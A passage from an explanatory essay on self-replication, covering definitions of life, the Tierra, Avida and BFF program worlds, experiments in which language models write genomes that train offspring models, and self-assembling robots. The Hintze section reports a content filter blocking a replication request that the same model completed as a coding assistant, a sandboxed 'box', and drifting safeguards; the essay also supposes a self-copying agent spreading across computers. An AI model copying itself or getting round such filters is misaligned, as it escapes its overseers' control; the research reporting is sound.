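Levin has since gone further and rejected the assumption that the question has one correct answer. In his view, calling something a machine is proposing a way to deal with it, which should be judged by its results. For example, treating a body as a mechanism suits an orthopaedic surgeon but not a psychotherapist. He arranges systems by what it takes to change their behaviour. A clock has to be rewired, but a thermostat can be given a new target, a dog can be trained, and a person can be given reasons. He thinks asking where machines end and living things begin leads to questions nobody can answer, such as whether a being made half of human cells and half of circuits is alive, or exactly when chemistry becomes a mind in a growing embryo.

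This is good advice for someone dealing with a software agent. An engineer can edit the agent's files, retrain it, change its instructions or argue with it in plain English, and can find out which works best only by experiment.

Levin's gradual cases don't prove as much as he wants, however, because two things can differ even when there is no exact point where one becomes the other, as with day and night. A description can also be useful without being true of the whole thing. Nicholson had already distinguished using a metaphor as a research tool from using it as a theory. He argued that the machine metaphor works so well in biology because the parts of an organism, like machines, serve something beyond themselves, in this case the organism. Surgeons would therefore succeed by treating a hip as a mechanism whether or not the patient is one.

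Levin would deny that there is any further fact about what the patient "really is". But some facts do not depend on anyone's approach, such as whether the agent on the rented computer makes its own chips and whether it would keep running for ten years without human maintenance. People who describe the agent differently should still agree on these facts.

López-Díaz and Gershenson try to make this sort of question testable. They object to theories that see agency wherever something returns to a stable state, since a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell all do that. They accept that the ends of an organism come from within, but treat this as one dimension among several and not as a test that could sort every organism from every possible machine. In place of a single property they define four:

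- *Autonomy* means regenerating the constraints that make up the system.
- *Goal-directedness* means acting in ways that favour the system's own survival.
- *Agency* means using anticipation, arising within the system, to adjust how it deals with its surroundings.
- *Open-endedness* means being able to remake the terms on which it survives, including what it senses and what counts as success.

A system need not acquire the four in a fixed order. One of their test cases is the xenobot, a moving cluster of frog cells whose shape was designed by a computer program. It is a good choice because its material is living but its body is engineered, so its origin doesn't settle whether it is an organism or a machine. An AI agent is a different kind of mixture. It can plan several steps ahead, which resembles anticipation, but it doesn't regenerate anything it is made of.

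### Asking the experts

*Organism* usually means a living thing, so an agreed definition of life would help distinguish organisms from machines. But an appendix to *On the Liveliness of Artificial Life* (2023) lists 135 proposed definitions, the earliest from 1855.

Bender and colleagues, who include Levin and Agüera y Arcas, looked for patterns in the disagreement. They emailed researchers who had published on related topics and asked them to define life in about three sentences. They used 68 answers, including two from members of the team. Forty-one of the respondents worked in the United States and nine in Britain.

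Three language models then compared the definitions in pairs, giving each pair a score, *r*, from −1 for complete conflict to 1 for full agreement. Each model scored every pair three times in each order, so each pair's final score is the average of 18. The researchers converted the scores into distances with the formula *d* = √(2(1 − *r*)), so identical definitions are 0 apart and opposed ones are 2 apart. A clustering program then merged the nearest definitions, then the nearest groups, and stopped before joining ideas that were clearly different.

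This left eight groups, which a language model named. The largest, "Cognitive Autonomy", has 24 definitions, which describe life as a self-maintaining system that pursues goals and processes information. Another 21 fall under "Dissipative Self-Organizing Systems" and emphasize boundaries and the flow of energy. The two groups centred on self-replication contain only 11 definitions in total. Four respondents doubted that a general definition was worth having, and two thought that the line between living and non-living exists only in the observer's mind. The other two groups are small and emphasize movement and relationship.

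These respondents cared more about self-maintenance than about reproduction, but Bender and colleagues say that they chose the respondents by hand and that the sample does not represent any field. Of the definitions, 54 per cent treat life as a matter of degree. Levin also holds this view, and a different team might have invited different people.

The groups are not very firm. Working separately, the three models produced between 7 and 11 groups, and all three agreed on whether two definitions belonged together for only 53.7 per cent of pairs. The physicist Chris Adami, for example, defined life as information that can replicate itself. In the supplementary files to *What Lives?* (Bender, Kofman and colleagues, 2026, *Biological Theory* version), one analysis places him with two others under "Self-Replicating Systems", while another file lists him as one of nine under "Informational Emergence".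 The models were also judging the wording of short texts, and they may make similar judgements because they were trained on similar material. Above all, grouping the definitions cannot show which of them is correct.

Bender and colleagues cite philosophers who regard the search for a definition of life as futile, including Edouard Machery, Carol Cleland and Christopher Chyba. Machery argues that the search fails whether the aim is to define the everyday concept or a scientific one. People do not apply the everyday concept by strict conditions, and several sciences already have their own definitions, suited to their own work, with no basis for choosing between them. Cleland and Chyba compare the project to defining water before anyone knew about molecules. People could list water's properties, but they needed a theory to learn that it was H₂O. Biologists likewise need a general theory of life,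 but they have only one example to work from, since all known organisms are related.

We can still find out whether a particular system repairs itself, varies or serves a user, but we cannot expect a single word to sum up the answers.

### The copied agent beside a virus, a mule and a car factory

The table applies each criterion to the agent on the rented computer and to three more familiar things.

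| Criterion | Agent that copies itself | Virus | Mule | Car factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces | Yes, on a computer that already exists | Yes, inside a living cell | No | No, it makes cars |
| Intrinsic purpose | No; hard to classify if nobody uses it any more | Doubtful: it serves no user but does not maintain itself | Yes, even while it carries a farmer's loads | No |
| Autopoiesis | No | No, the cell makes its parts | Yes | No, it buys its robots |
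| Closure to efficient causation | No, its chips and operating system come from outside | No, it uses the cell's protein-making machinery | Yes, apart from vitamins | No |
| Agency through self-manufacture | No | No | Yes | No |
| Darwinian evolution | Not while the copies are exact; never, if life must be chemical | Yes, though it is not self-sustaining | No | No |
| Tied to its own hardware | No | Yes for each particle, though a laboratory can store the genetic sequence as data | Yes | Mostly, though the drawings could survive a fire |
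| Useful to an agent (the proposed new definition of a machine) | Yes | Only if someone puts it to use | Yes | Yes |
| What changes its behaviour | Instructions, retraining or editing its files | Altering its genes or its host | Training | Re-engineering |

The mule maintains itself for decades but leaves no descendants, while the virus leaves thousands but does not maintain itself. The agent resembles the virus in most respects, but it does not yet evolve and can survive the loss of any particular computer. The car factory builds more than the other three combined, yet it fails every test for an organism except the one about hardware, which the mule also passes.

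Autopoiesis, closure and self-manufacture give the same answers for all four examples, so it would be a mistake to count their rows separately. López-Díaz and Gershenson treat closure to efficient causation and related ideas as descriptions of one underlying property. The main disagreement is between self-maintenance, reproduction, evolution and usefulness, no two of which sort the examples in the same way.

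The division between tools and organisms works well enough for hammers and wild horses, because a hammer has almost none of an organism's properties and a wild horse has almost all of them. People can therefore infer a lot from either word. They assume that a tool will stay where its owner left it and that an organism has a life of its own to protect. Both inferences fail for the self-replicating agent. A company may own it and use it for bookkeeping, yet it may still spread to a thousand computers. It may also spread like an infection without having any stake in its own survival.

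The answers in the agent's column can also change, one at a time. If the copies began to vary, a population of agents could start to evolve without getting any closer to making its own chips.

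## Programs that replicate and evolve inside computers

Neither Conn nor von Neumann could watch reproduction build complicated machines over many generations. Researchers can now watch for this in programs, because a program can copy itself in under a second and they can keep a complete record of its descendants.

### Tierra and its parasites

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, the biologist Ray (1991) described how programs compete to copy themselves in Tierra, the computer world that McMullin and colleagues later used. He compared processor time to energy and memory to living space. The memory held 60,000 instructions, and each program occupied a block of it. Tierra's operating system ran the programs in turn, a few instructions at a time. Once programs filled about 80 per cent of the memory, the operating system began deleting them, generally the oldest first, although it deleted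 programs that made many errors sooner.

Ray wrote the first program, called the ancestor, which has 80 instructions. It locates its beginning and end, subtracts to find its length, requests a free block of memory of that length and copies itself into the block one instruction at a time. The copy then runs independently. Unlike von Neumann's machine, the ancestor has no separate description of itself, because the instructions it runs are also the ones it copies. The first copy takes 839 steps, and after about 400,000 steps some 375 programs fill the available space.

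The operating system created variation by flipping one random bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copied, so roughly one in every 12 to 31 copies of the ancestor contained a copying error. It also flipped bits elsewhere in memory at a lower rate.

One such error produces a parasite. Programs in Tierra find places in their code by searching for short patterns of markers. The ancestor marks its copying routine with 1100 and the end of its code with 1110. If a bit flips in the third marker of the first pattern, 1100 becomes 1110, and the program measures its length as 45 instructions instead of 80. It copies only those 45, so its offspring has no copying routine.

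That 45-instruction offspring cannot reproduce alone, but its search for the pattern 1100 continues into the surrounding memory, usually for 200 to 400 instructions. Tierra prevents programs from writing in one another's blocks but lets them read and run one another's code. If a full-length program is close enough, the shorter one copies itself by running its neighbour's copying routine. It has little more than half as much to copy, so it reproduces faster. The host loses nothing directly, but it has to compete with the parasite for space.

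Parasites usually appeared within the first few million steps. Programs of 79 instructions then evolved resistance to them, and a 51-instruction descendant of the parasite overcame this resistance. Other programs exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran their copying routine, the routine kept control of the parasite's processor and used it to copy the host. These programs drove the parasites to extinction. Some of their descendants could copy themselves only when they lay next to others of their kind, and cheats then evolved that exploited these groups. The smallest evolved program that could reproduce without a host had 22 instructions.

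Ray designed the ancestor only to copy itself and did not plan any of these relationships. Tierra therefore shows that evolution by natural selection does not require biological material. The evolution is real, not just simulated, because a program that copies itself in Tierra produces a second actual program. These programs fit Eörs Szathmáry's idea of units of evolution that are not living systems, since they reproduce and vary but have no metabolism beyond the processor time they receive.

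However, Ray designed Tierra to make evolution possible. In the machine code of ordinary computers, almost any random change stops a program from working. He gave Tierra only 32 instructions, a number close to the size of the genetic code, and based its pattern matching on the way molecules recognize one another by shape. Safety was another reason to invent a computer instead of using a real one. Replicators that evolved in real machine code might become viruses that nobody could eradicate, because they would keep changing. In Tierra they were only data, like the text in a word processor.

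### Avida and the evolution of a complex ability

Most of the abilities that evolved in Tierra were ways of copying or of exploiting another program's copying. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) investigated whether programs could also evolve a complicated ability unrelated to reproduction. They used Avida, a similar world in which the ancestor program has 50 instructions and copying is also imperfect. A program in Avida could gain extra processing speed by computing any of nine logical functions.

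The hardest function, EQU, compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ. Avida's language has only one logical operation, *nand*, and a program must combine at least five *nand* operations to compute EQU. Computing one of the simplest functions doubled a program's speed, while computing EQU multiplied it by 32.

The ancestor could compute none of the nine functions. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In another 360 populations, one or two of the simpler functions were not rewarded, and EQU evolved in 124 (34 per cent), so no particular simpler function was necessary. But the programs that computed EQU had built on simpler functions, and EQU evolved only if selection favoured simpler functions too.

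Because Avida records every ancestor, Lenski and colleagues could reconstruct how EQU arose, which nobody can do from fossils. In one population it first appeared at the 111th step in the line of descent, counting only births at which the offspring differed from its parent. EQU depended on 35 of the program's 60 instructions. The mutation one step earlier had destroyed the program's ability to compute one of the simplest functions and cut its expected rate of reproduction by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation in the program that computed EQU, it could no longer compute EQU.

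These programs evolved logic because the experimenters rewarded it. Ray had objected to goals fixed in advance, arguing that artificial selection can never be as creative as natural selection, and parasitism had evolved in Tierra without anyone rewarding it. Avida falls somewhere between natural selection and breeding, because people set the rewards but the programs copied themselves and nobody chose which ones reproduced.

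### Replicators that nobody wrote

In both worlds a person wrote the first replicator. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that started without one. The researchers filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each consisting of 64 random bytes. In their language, BFF, only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. In each round, or *epoch*, they joined randomly chosen programs in pairs, ran each pair as a single program that could overwrite any part of itself, and then separated the halves and returned them to the soup. They set no goal and gave no rewards.

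If a replicator appears, it can copy itself over the programs it meets and take over the soup. Many copies of one program compress into a much smaller file than random bytes do, so the researchers used compression software to detect takeovers. Replicators took over within 16,000 epochs in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs.

The researchers concluded that replicators arose mostly because programs modified themselves and one another. A few random programs might have been replicators from the start, but this could not explain how often replicators took over, because takeovers occurred three times in 1,000 runs that lasted only 128 epochs. Random mutation did not seem to explain it either, because takeovers were about as common with mutation switched off.

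Two of the same researchers later helped to revise that conclusion. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) used a test that could recognize a single replicator before it spread. When programs interacted, the researchers had to test 5 million on average before the first replicator appeared. When they instead generated programs from uniformly random bytes, they had to test 29 million, so interaction did help. But they needed only 450,000 programs when they made about half of the random bytes instructions, and 94,000 when they also increased the frequency of a particular number that helps a program copy itself to the right place.

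Interaction is therefore not an especially good way to find replicators in BFF, though they need it to spread, since a program that never meets another has nowhere to put a copy. The faster searches benefited from the researchers' knowledge of what a replicator needs, but *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) reports that John Koza had already found replicators among Lisp programs by random search.

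Whether replicators emerge depends heavily on the programming language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried a version of Forth in which a single byte can copy itself, and replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, none emerged after billions of executions. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator the researchers could write by hand was 60 bytes long. A modified version of the language allowed a 25-byte replicator, but none emerged there either. In both versions, a handwritten replicator often took over the soup once the researchers added it. Self-replication can therefore begin without anyone designing a replicator, but so far only in systems whose designers made short replicators possible.

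### A language model that trains its own child

These programs are far simpler than the AI agent on the rented computer, but the agent copies itself exactly, so selection has no variation to act on. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) tested ways a language model could reproduce with variation.

In most of Hintze's experiments, a model passes on a computer program called the *genome*. The model writes out this program when given the prompt "Let there be life!" Software that he calls the box then carries out one cycle of reproduction.

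1. The box runs the genome in an empty folder. The genome writes a second program, the trainer.
2. The box runs the trainer on a file that contains the genome. The trainer builds a new model with random weights and trains it to write out the genome in response to the prompt.
3. The box gives the new model the prompt and records its answer one byte at a time. This text is the genome of the next generation.

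The genome is both the program that makes the child and the text that the child learns, the same double use that von Neumann made of his description. Errors enter at the third step, where the model assigns a probability to every possible byte at each position in the text, and the box draws one according to those probabilities. Even a well-trained model leaves some chance of a wrong byte, and any mistake becomes part of the next genome.

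The parent's weights do not pass to the child. The box blocks each model's access to the network and to other models' folders, so a child cannot copy its parent's file. The box also supplies the processors, the Python language and the procedure for drawing text, which Hintze compares to what a host cell supplies to a virus. But these models build more of each offspring than the file-copying agent does, because the genome specifies the child's neural network and training sets all its weights from scratch.

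Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the first genome and ran the experiments under Hintze's direction. The genome is 1,791 bytes long and trains a small transformer with about 1.2 million weights. Transformers are the type of network used in large language models. Hintze followed one line of descent for three generations and drew 20 offspring genomes from the trained transformer in each. The number that were exact copies of their parent was 14 in the first generation, 15 in the second and 14 in the third.

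All the inexact copies failed to reproduce, because almost every character in the genome was working code. One of them saved its child as "ox.tering.model" instead of "offspring.model", and the box could not find it. To test whether a harmless mutation would be inherited, Hintze added 1,027 bytes of comments, which Python ignores. In one offspring, the word "ever" became "evs" in a comment. All 20 of its children had the same change, as did all 20 children of one of them.

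Other language models could write such genomes too. Hintze gave them a description of the box and up to five attempts each, with a report after every failure. Five of nine leading models wrote a genome whose offspring also reproduced. So did two of seven models whose weights anyone can download; those two had 27 and 31 billion weights. None of the 18 models he ran on local computers succeeded. Opus 5.5 had written the first genome as a coding assistant, but the provider's content filter blocked this request when Hintze sent it to the model directly.

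### How accurate the copying is

*Copy fidelity* is the fraction of a replicator's offspring that are exact copies of it. It depends on the error rate and on the length of the genome. If each byte has the same independent chance *e* of being wrong, a genome of *L* bytes comes out exact with probability

*F* = (1 − *e*)^*L*

In the first generation, *F* was 14/20, or 0.7, and *L* was 1,791. Solving for the error rate gives

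*e* = 1 − 0.7^(1/1,791) ≈ 0.0002

which is about one error per 5,000 bytes. All three generations together had 43 exact copies in 60, which gives about one per 5,400. With so few offspring, both figures are rough.

The errors are probably not independent, either. In "ox.tering", four consecutive wrong bytes replace the "ffsp" of "offspring", which suggests that one wrong byte makes the next more likely. It is safer to read the figure as one slip per 5,000 bytes, where a slip may corrupt several bytes.

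Longer genomes are much less likely to be copied exactly. At the same error rate, a genome of 10,000 bytes would be copied exactly about 14 per cent of the time, and one of 50,000 bytes about once in 22,000 attempts. A genome that carries much more than the instructions for copying itself therefore needs either a lower error rate or a design in which most errors do no harm.

### Selection improves a bad replicator

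The first genome already copied itself too well for selection to improve it much. Hintze therefore started a population from a deliberately bad replicator, whose models learned so slowly that only about 5.5 per cent of their offspring were exact copies. Its genome included 48 short lines that together determined the model's size and how it learned. A mutation in one of these lines could change a setting slightly without stopping the program.

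Each generation had 100 models, and each model received the same computing budget, *B*. Training the model used up an amount *C*, and every offspring cost a further amount *R*. A working model therefore produced

*k* = (*B* − *C*) / *R*

offspring, rounded down. In trillions of arithmetic operations, *B* was 40 and *R* was 1. Training took 15.6 for the ancestor, which left enough for 24 offspring. The box then put everyone's offspring in a pool and drew the next 100 at random. A model could gain by training more cheaply, which allowed more offspring, or by copying its genome more accurately, so that more of the offspring worked.

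Average copy fidelity rose from 5.5 per cent to 92 per cent in 16 generations. The genome was about 2,750 bytes long, so by the formula above, the error rate fell from about one per 950 bytes to one per 33,000. The population nearly died out, with only 7 to 12 of the 100 models able to reproduce in generations 1 to 3.

Two mutations account for the improvement. Each deleted a line break, which disabled two of the short lines. The first made the model slightly larger, and a model with it made 12 exact copies in 21 offspring, compared with 2 in 24 for the ancestor. The second made the model learn faster, and a model with both made 21 exact copies in 25 offspring. All 88 working models in the last generation had inherited both mutations.

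The box never scored how well a model copied. In an earlier experiment, Hintze had instead chosen parents by how fast they replicated. A mutant appeared that was extremely fast because it hardly trained its model, and in generation 17 it was chosen for 99 of the 100 parent places. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in generation 18.

### What selection ignores drifts away

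A genome can carry things unrelated to copying. Hintze followed three more lines of descent, keeping one child at each step and discarding its parent. One genome carried an abridged short story, another 100 facts, and the third a controller for a simple game.

In the game, a small agent has to catch narrow blocks as they fall and avoid wide ones. It has two sensors on each side of a blind spot, so it cannot distinguish the blocks from a single reading and has to remember what it detected earlier. The controller is a table of 64 letters that determines the agent's next move and what it remembers. The first table was random and handled 47.5 per cent of the test blocks correctly. No controller without memory can do better than 77.5 per cent. The line of descent exceeded that score by step 8 and had a perfect controller at step 107, after an hour and a quarter on one graphics processor.

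It could improve so fast because the trainer kept the model's predictions of the controller uncertain. The trainer showed the model eight versions of the genome at a time, with about one in 16 controller letters changed at random. The model therefore learned the controller less firmly than the rest of the genome, and each child's controller table differed from its parent's in about four letters.

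An ordinary search program that changed the table directly made progress at about the same rate. The model was therefore not especially good at finding good controllers, although it did produce and pass on the variation itself. The selection was also artificial, because the box scored the controllers and favoured the best.

Parts that did not affect selection gradually changed. In the story, "answer" became "answe", and two deletions cut the text from 2,141 to 1,282 bytes. After 300 steps, 26 of the 100 fact lines had mutated, including one that now read "Sporo played at Wimbledon", and the model answered 84 questions correctly instead of all 100. The copying machinery also drifted in the game-playing line, where the amount of computation did not affect selection. An early mutation doubled the computation needed for each copy. A later one damaged the part of the trainer that varied the controller,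 so that it could no longer produce three of the twelve letters. A safeguard that did not help a model reproduce would presumably drift too.

### Mutating the weights

Training every child from scratch takes much more computation than copying a file of weights. Hintze tried to combine copying with variation by using a model that writes a program to copy the model's weights and change a few at random. The child inherits the changed weights and uses them to write its own version of the program, which also contains a controller for the block game.

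These models had 10,761 weights. At the highest of the four mutation rates he tested, each weight had a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing, so a child differed from its parent in about one weight on average. The lowest rate was about 33 times lower. For each rate, he ran 100 populations of 100 models for up to 5,000 generations.

Most populations died out, stalled or stopped mutating. The ancestor's controller handled half of the blocks correctly, and the average among working models rose only to between 57 and 60 per cent at every mutation rate. The best population peaked at 77 per cent, within its first 1,400 generations. At the highest mutation rate, 75 of the 100 populations died out because damage to the copying program accumulated faster than selection could remove it. Code made up 1,430 of the 2,030 bytes that each model wrote, so most mutations with any visible effect changed the code.

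In another 12 populations at the highest rate, mutation stopped after the models began to write a `#` in the middle of the line that changed the weights. This turned the rest of the line into a comment, so the program still copied the weights but no longer altered them. These models had an immediate advantage because none of their children carried a new lethal mutation. Their descendants took over, and evolution stopped. The same change arose independently in all 12 populations. Hintze tried to prevent it in 80 further populations by not letting exact copies reproduce, and all 80 died out.

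Hintze concludes that evolution in such models may limit itself. Selection also favours accurate copying in organisms, but they cannot reduce their errors to zero, whereas software can if it controls its own mutation rate. In Tierra, no program could switch mutation off, because the operating system flipped the bits. If the game in Hintze's model had changed over time, populations that still varied might have overtaken those that had stopped, although Hintze cites earlier work in which selection lowered mutation rates even where higher rates would have been better in the long term.

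### A real language model

The models in all these experiments were tiny and learned little except their own genomes. For a more realistic test, Hintze used Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest general-purpose language models, with about 600 million weights. It was too small to write a genome on its own, so he trained it to produce one of 14,258 bytes.

A genome of that size cannot hold everything the model has learned, so it makes the parent generate a large amount of text. It then trains a child, starting from random weights, to match the parent's probabilities for each next *token* (a word or piece of a word). It also trains the child to write the genome.

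After training on about 2 billion tokens, the child reproduced the genome well. Of 16 offspring texts, 11 were exact copies and two more would still have worked. The child had learned much less of what its parent knew. To measure this, Hintze compared how far each model exceeded random guessing on seven standard tests:

recovery = (child's score − chance) / (parent's score − chance)

Recovery is the child's margin over chance divided by the parent's. If guessing scores 25 per cent on a test, the parent scores 65 and the child scores 39, recovery is 14/40, or 0.35. The actual child averaged 0.36. It answered 28 of 100 factual questions, compared with 79 for its parent.

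More training would improve the child, though it isn't clear by how much. The curve that best fits the results levels off at about 0.41, but a straight line fits them almost as well. The parent had trained on about 36 trillion tokens, some 18,000 times as many as the child. Making the child took about two days on a rented data-centre processor and cost $100 to $200, or took three days on a consumer graphics card. Hintze estimates that making 100 children, each trained on five times as much text, would take about four and a half years on one such card.

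He did not produce a lasting lineage. A less thoroughly trained child wrote a genome that trained a grandchild, but the grandchild was trained on only 100 million tokens, and none of its offspring worked. Even with more training, he expects each generation to lose some of the previous one's knowledge, because a model learns least about things that rarely appear in its parent's output.

No model in these experiments could both write a replicator and reproduce by training a child with little computation. The smallest model that wrote a working genome has 27 billion weights, 45 times as many as Qwen3-0.6B. Hintze considers tiny replicators the more immediate danger, because selection could adapt one to exploit a security flaw as readily as to catch blocks. For large models, he suggests a method he did not test, in which the model would copy its weights exactly, then train the copy further on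 a collection of texts that it also passes on with changes. Each child would start with everything its parent had learned and would need only a little more training.

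## Robots and living cells that build new bodies

Hintze's models reproduced on computers that already existed. A machine that reproduces its body also needs motors, batteries and grippers, and something has to make them. Engineers have built robots that assemble working copies of themselves, and biologists have watched clusters of frog cells sweep loose cells into new clusters. In both cases, the parents assembled their offspring from ready-made parts or cells.

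### Counting what a machine supplies for itself

Closure is the share of its needs that a self-replicating machine can supply for itself. It is easiest to judge separately for parts, energy and information. A machine has complete closure of parts if it can make every component from raw material that it finds. It has closure of energy if it gathers its own power, and closure of information if it holds its own design and directs its own construction without an operator. A robot with a solar panel and a good program could have closure of energy and information but lack complete closure of parts because it can't make its own screws.

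Closure of parts also depends on whether we measure it by mass or by number of parts. Suppose a 10-kilogram robot can cast its own 9.5-kilogram frame but cannot make the 49 small motors, bearings and circuits inside it, which are harder to make. Its closure is 95 per cent by mass and 2 per cent by number of parts.

The most ambitious design was never built. In the summer of 1980, NASA and the American Society for Engineering Education gathered a team at Santa Clara University to plan a factory that could reproduce on the Moon. Robotic loaders would strip-mine the soil, a chemical plant would refine it, and a casting robot would pour molten rock and metal into plaster moulds. Solar cells on pillars would provide power, and vehicles with mechanical arms would assemble the next factory. The team thought the factory could supply 90 to 96 per cent of what it needed to copy itself. The rest, which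 the team called "vitamins", would come from Earth. The plan included a machine for making microchips, but the team admitted that shipping chips from Earth might be more practical.

Importing even a few per cent of a factory's mass limits growth, because every descendant needs the same share. If a factory weighs 100 tonnes and has 95 per cent closure by mass, each new one needs 5 tonnes from Earth and a thousand need 5,000 tonnes, so the factories cannot multiply faster than the shipments arrive. Scarce raw materials can also slow growth. The lunar factory needed chlorine to extract aluminium, and chlorine is so rare in lunar soil that it limited the growth rate more than any other element.

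People have built a more modest machine, the RepRap, a desktop 3D printer that began as a project at the University of Bath. It prints many of its own plastic parts. In 2008, within minutes of being completed, the first "child" RepRap printed a part for a "grandchild". But owners buy the motors, electronics and metal rods, and assemble the machine by hand. Butler imagined a similar arrangement in *Erewhon*, with people serving as part of the machine's reproductive system.

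A machine can build things from the same kinds of parts it is made of and still be unable to replicate itself. Freitas and Merkle describe a factory that students and professors at the University of Massachusetts built entirely from LEGO in the mid-1990s. It assembled LEGO cars in seven steps, but it could not assemble a LEGO factory.

### Copies from prepared modules

The simplest physical replicators have almost no closure. In the 1950s the British geneticist Lionel Penrose cut two kinds of wooden blocks, A and B, with interlocking hooks. When he shook a row of loose blocks, they only bumped into one another. If he first added an A hooked to a B, the tilted pair tipped its neighbours so that they hooked together too, forming more AB pairs. A BA pair produced BA pairs instead. *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* counts such assembly from existing parts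 as the simplest form of self-replication. The blocks have heredity, but with only two variants they can evolve no more than a crystal can.

Robots can assemble parts through deliberate movement instead of shaking. In 1987 the computer scientist Mitchel Resnick imagined LEGO machines that would build new LEGO factory machines, but thought this would probably not be feasible for many years, if ever. Freitas and Merkle report that engineers built such machines 14 years later. The review *Swarm Robotic Behaviors and Current Applications* describes a LEGO robot by Jackrit Suthakorn and colleagues that works without an operator. The robot follows lines on the ground to four ready-made subsystems and joins them into a second robot, held together by magnets and shaped blocks. The researchers had already loaded the program into the second robot's controller, so the first robot built the body without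 copying the program.

Viktor Zykov and colleagues at Cornell University used smaller and more uniform parts in 2005. Their robot was a tower of four cubes. Each cube had two halves that could swivel against each other, and electromagnets to grip its neighbours. The tower bent over, picked up loose cubes and stacked them beside itself. It could not reach the top of a tower as tall as itself, so the unfinished copy bent down to help with the last stages. Replication took about two and a half minutes. People kept the feeding points stocked with cubes, and the table supplied electricity. Every cube came with a motor and the full replication program, so the offspring got its instructions from the supplied parts.

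More recent designs let a robot choose what to build. *Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms* describes a robot that moves like an inchworm across a lattice of small blocks, or *voxels*, carrying one at a time. It can rearrange the lattice, build another robot like itself or build a larger one. Magnets hold the blocks to the lattice, so a robot built lying flat would stick to the floor, a problem that did not arise in von Neumann's reservoir. The parent therefore starts with a gripper and a control block, which anchor the child at one end, and builds outwards from there. The parent's gripper can directly handle only three kinds of component.

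All these machines use the idea that a complicated organism can be broken down into many elementary units. The review *Toward Growing Robots* traces this idea to von Neumann and credits the Japanese engineer Toshio Fukuda with first applying it to robots. Interchangeable modules make assembly easy, but most of the work is in making the modules. Freitas and Merkle point out that each module has to be fairly complex, and that in most designs the robot cannot make its own. Only one of the early proposals they list included building the modules from simpler parts.

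### Designing a body together with its controller

The robots so far copy designs that people gave them. Engineers have tried separately to automate the search for better designs.

A robot's body and its *controller*, the program that moves it, are useful only in combination. If a search gives a good walker longer legs, the old controller may make it fall over, and the search will reject a body that could have walked faster with a new controller. Joint evolution varies both the body and the controller and scores how well the whole robot moves.

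In 2000, Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack used a computer to design both the bodies of robots, made of bars, joints and actuators, and the artificial neurons that controlled them. The computer scored each simulated robot by how far it travelled, and altered the better ones. A 3D printer then made the bodies of the best designs, but a person had to insert the motors. The finished robots moved much as the simulation had predicted, but they could not design or print anything.

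A simulation always differs somewhat from the world, and evolution will favour designs that benefit from the difference. Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida (2015), in *Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development*, avoided this problem by using no simulation. Their "mother robot" designed and built 500 small moving robots, observing how they moved and using the results to design the next ones. *The trade-off between morphology and control in the co-optimized design of robots* describes a related system in which the mother robot is an industrial arm with a gripper and a hot-glue valve. Each child robot is made of two 6-centimetre cubes that already contain a battery, a small computer, a radio and a motor each. The arm sets the orientation of the cubes and how far one is offset from the other.

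The name "mother" fits the arm only loosely, because the robots it builds are nothing like it and cannot build robots of their own. The lineage therefore exists only in the arm's records. The modules are also glued together, and *EMERGE Modular Robot* notes that someone has to separate them by hand and clean them before the arm can use them again.

The Autonomous Robot Evolution project, run by universities in Britain and the Netherlands, made more of the body from scratch. It printed a plastic skeleton in whatever shape evolution had produced, and a robot arm then clipped in ready-made "organs", which contained motors and sensors and came with their electrical connections. This allows many more body shapes than gluing cubes does, but *EMERGE Modular Robot* points out that printing slows the process down and that the skeleton can't be reused. The system still did not make the organs, which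 are the hard part to make.

### Robots that grow by taking in other robots

An animal builds its body from what it eats. In *Robot Metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024) set two conditions for a robot to do something comparable. It must grow by its own abilities, with no physical help except from robots made of the same components. It may receive only energy and material, and the material must consist of robots or robot parts.

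The Truss Link is a bar-shaped module that lengthens from 28 to 43 centimetres and weighs 280 grams. A magnetic ball at each end turns freely, so links can join at almost any angle, and a link can let go by pulling the magnet inside. One link alone can only crawl forwards and backwards. In the main experiment, six links formed a triangle and a three-pointed star, which joined into a flat diamond with a tail. This crawled off a ledge and folded itself into a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick, which made it 66.5 per cent faster down a slope. Each step covered less ground, about 0.20 of a body length instead of 0.27, but took 16 seconds instead of 36.

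The robots could also replace a part. A link with a low battery contracts and releases its neighbours. In one test, a tetrahedron attached itself to a fresh link, shed the dead one, tipped itself over twice and picked up the replacement.

All of this satisfies the two conditions, which concern physical help and materials. But the system had little closure of information. A person at a keyboard steered the links in every physical test, sometimes using prepared scripts. Learning to fold the tetrahedron took 37 attempts. The researchers adjusted the course along the way, and the first success came on the sixth attempt after the last adjustment.

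To test what the links might do without an operator, Wyder and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations of 20 minutes each, in which the links moved at random. The flat diamond with a tail appeared in 44.3 per cent of them, though the researchers had chosen favourable starting positions. The tetrahedron never appeared. The researchers argue that it would have appeared eventually, since a person had made one, and conclude that the links could grow even by moving at random. The simulations are weak evidence for unaided growth, because 2,000 runs would produce no tetrahedron about 5 per cent of the time if the chance per run were 1 in 670, but the true chance could also be a million times smaller.

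In the experiment closest to reproduction, a tetrahedron robot with a walking stick acted as a crane. It stood on a platform, reached down through a slot and lifted the point where a triangle and a star had joined. The links below shuffled together into a new tetrahedron, which the crane lowered and released. After the last change to the set-up, this worked in three of ten attempts. The new robot lacked a walking stick, but the earlier experiment had shown that a tetrahedron could pick one up. Together, these steps make a complete cycle, although Wyder and colleagues did not report a new robot that went on to help form another in the same way.

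Their conditions are also useful for judging commercial announcements. In March 2025 the American company Figure announced a factory for up to 12,000 humanoid robots a year, and said its humanoids would help build others there. The phrase "robots building robots" can be true of such a factory, since humanoids do some of the assembly. But a humanoid there couldn't build another on its own. It depends on other machinery, human staff and a long chain of suppliers, so it fails both conditions.

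### Clusters of frog cells

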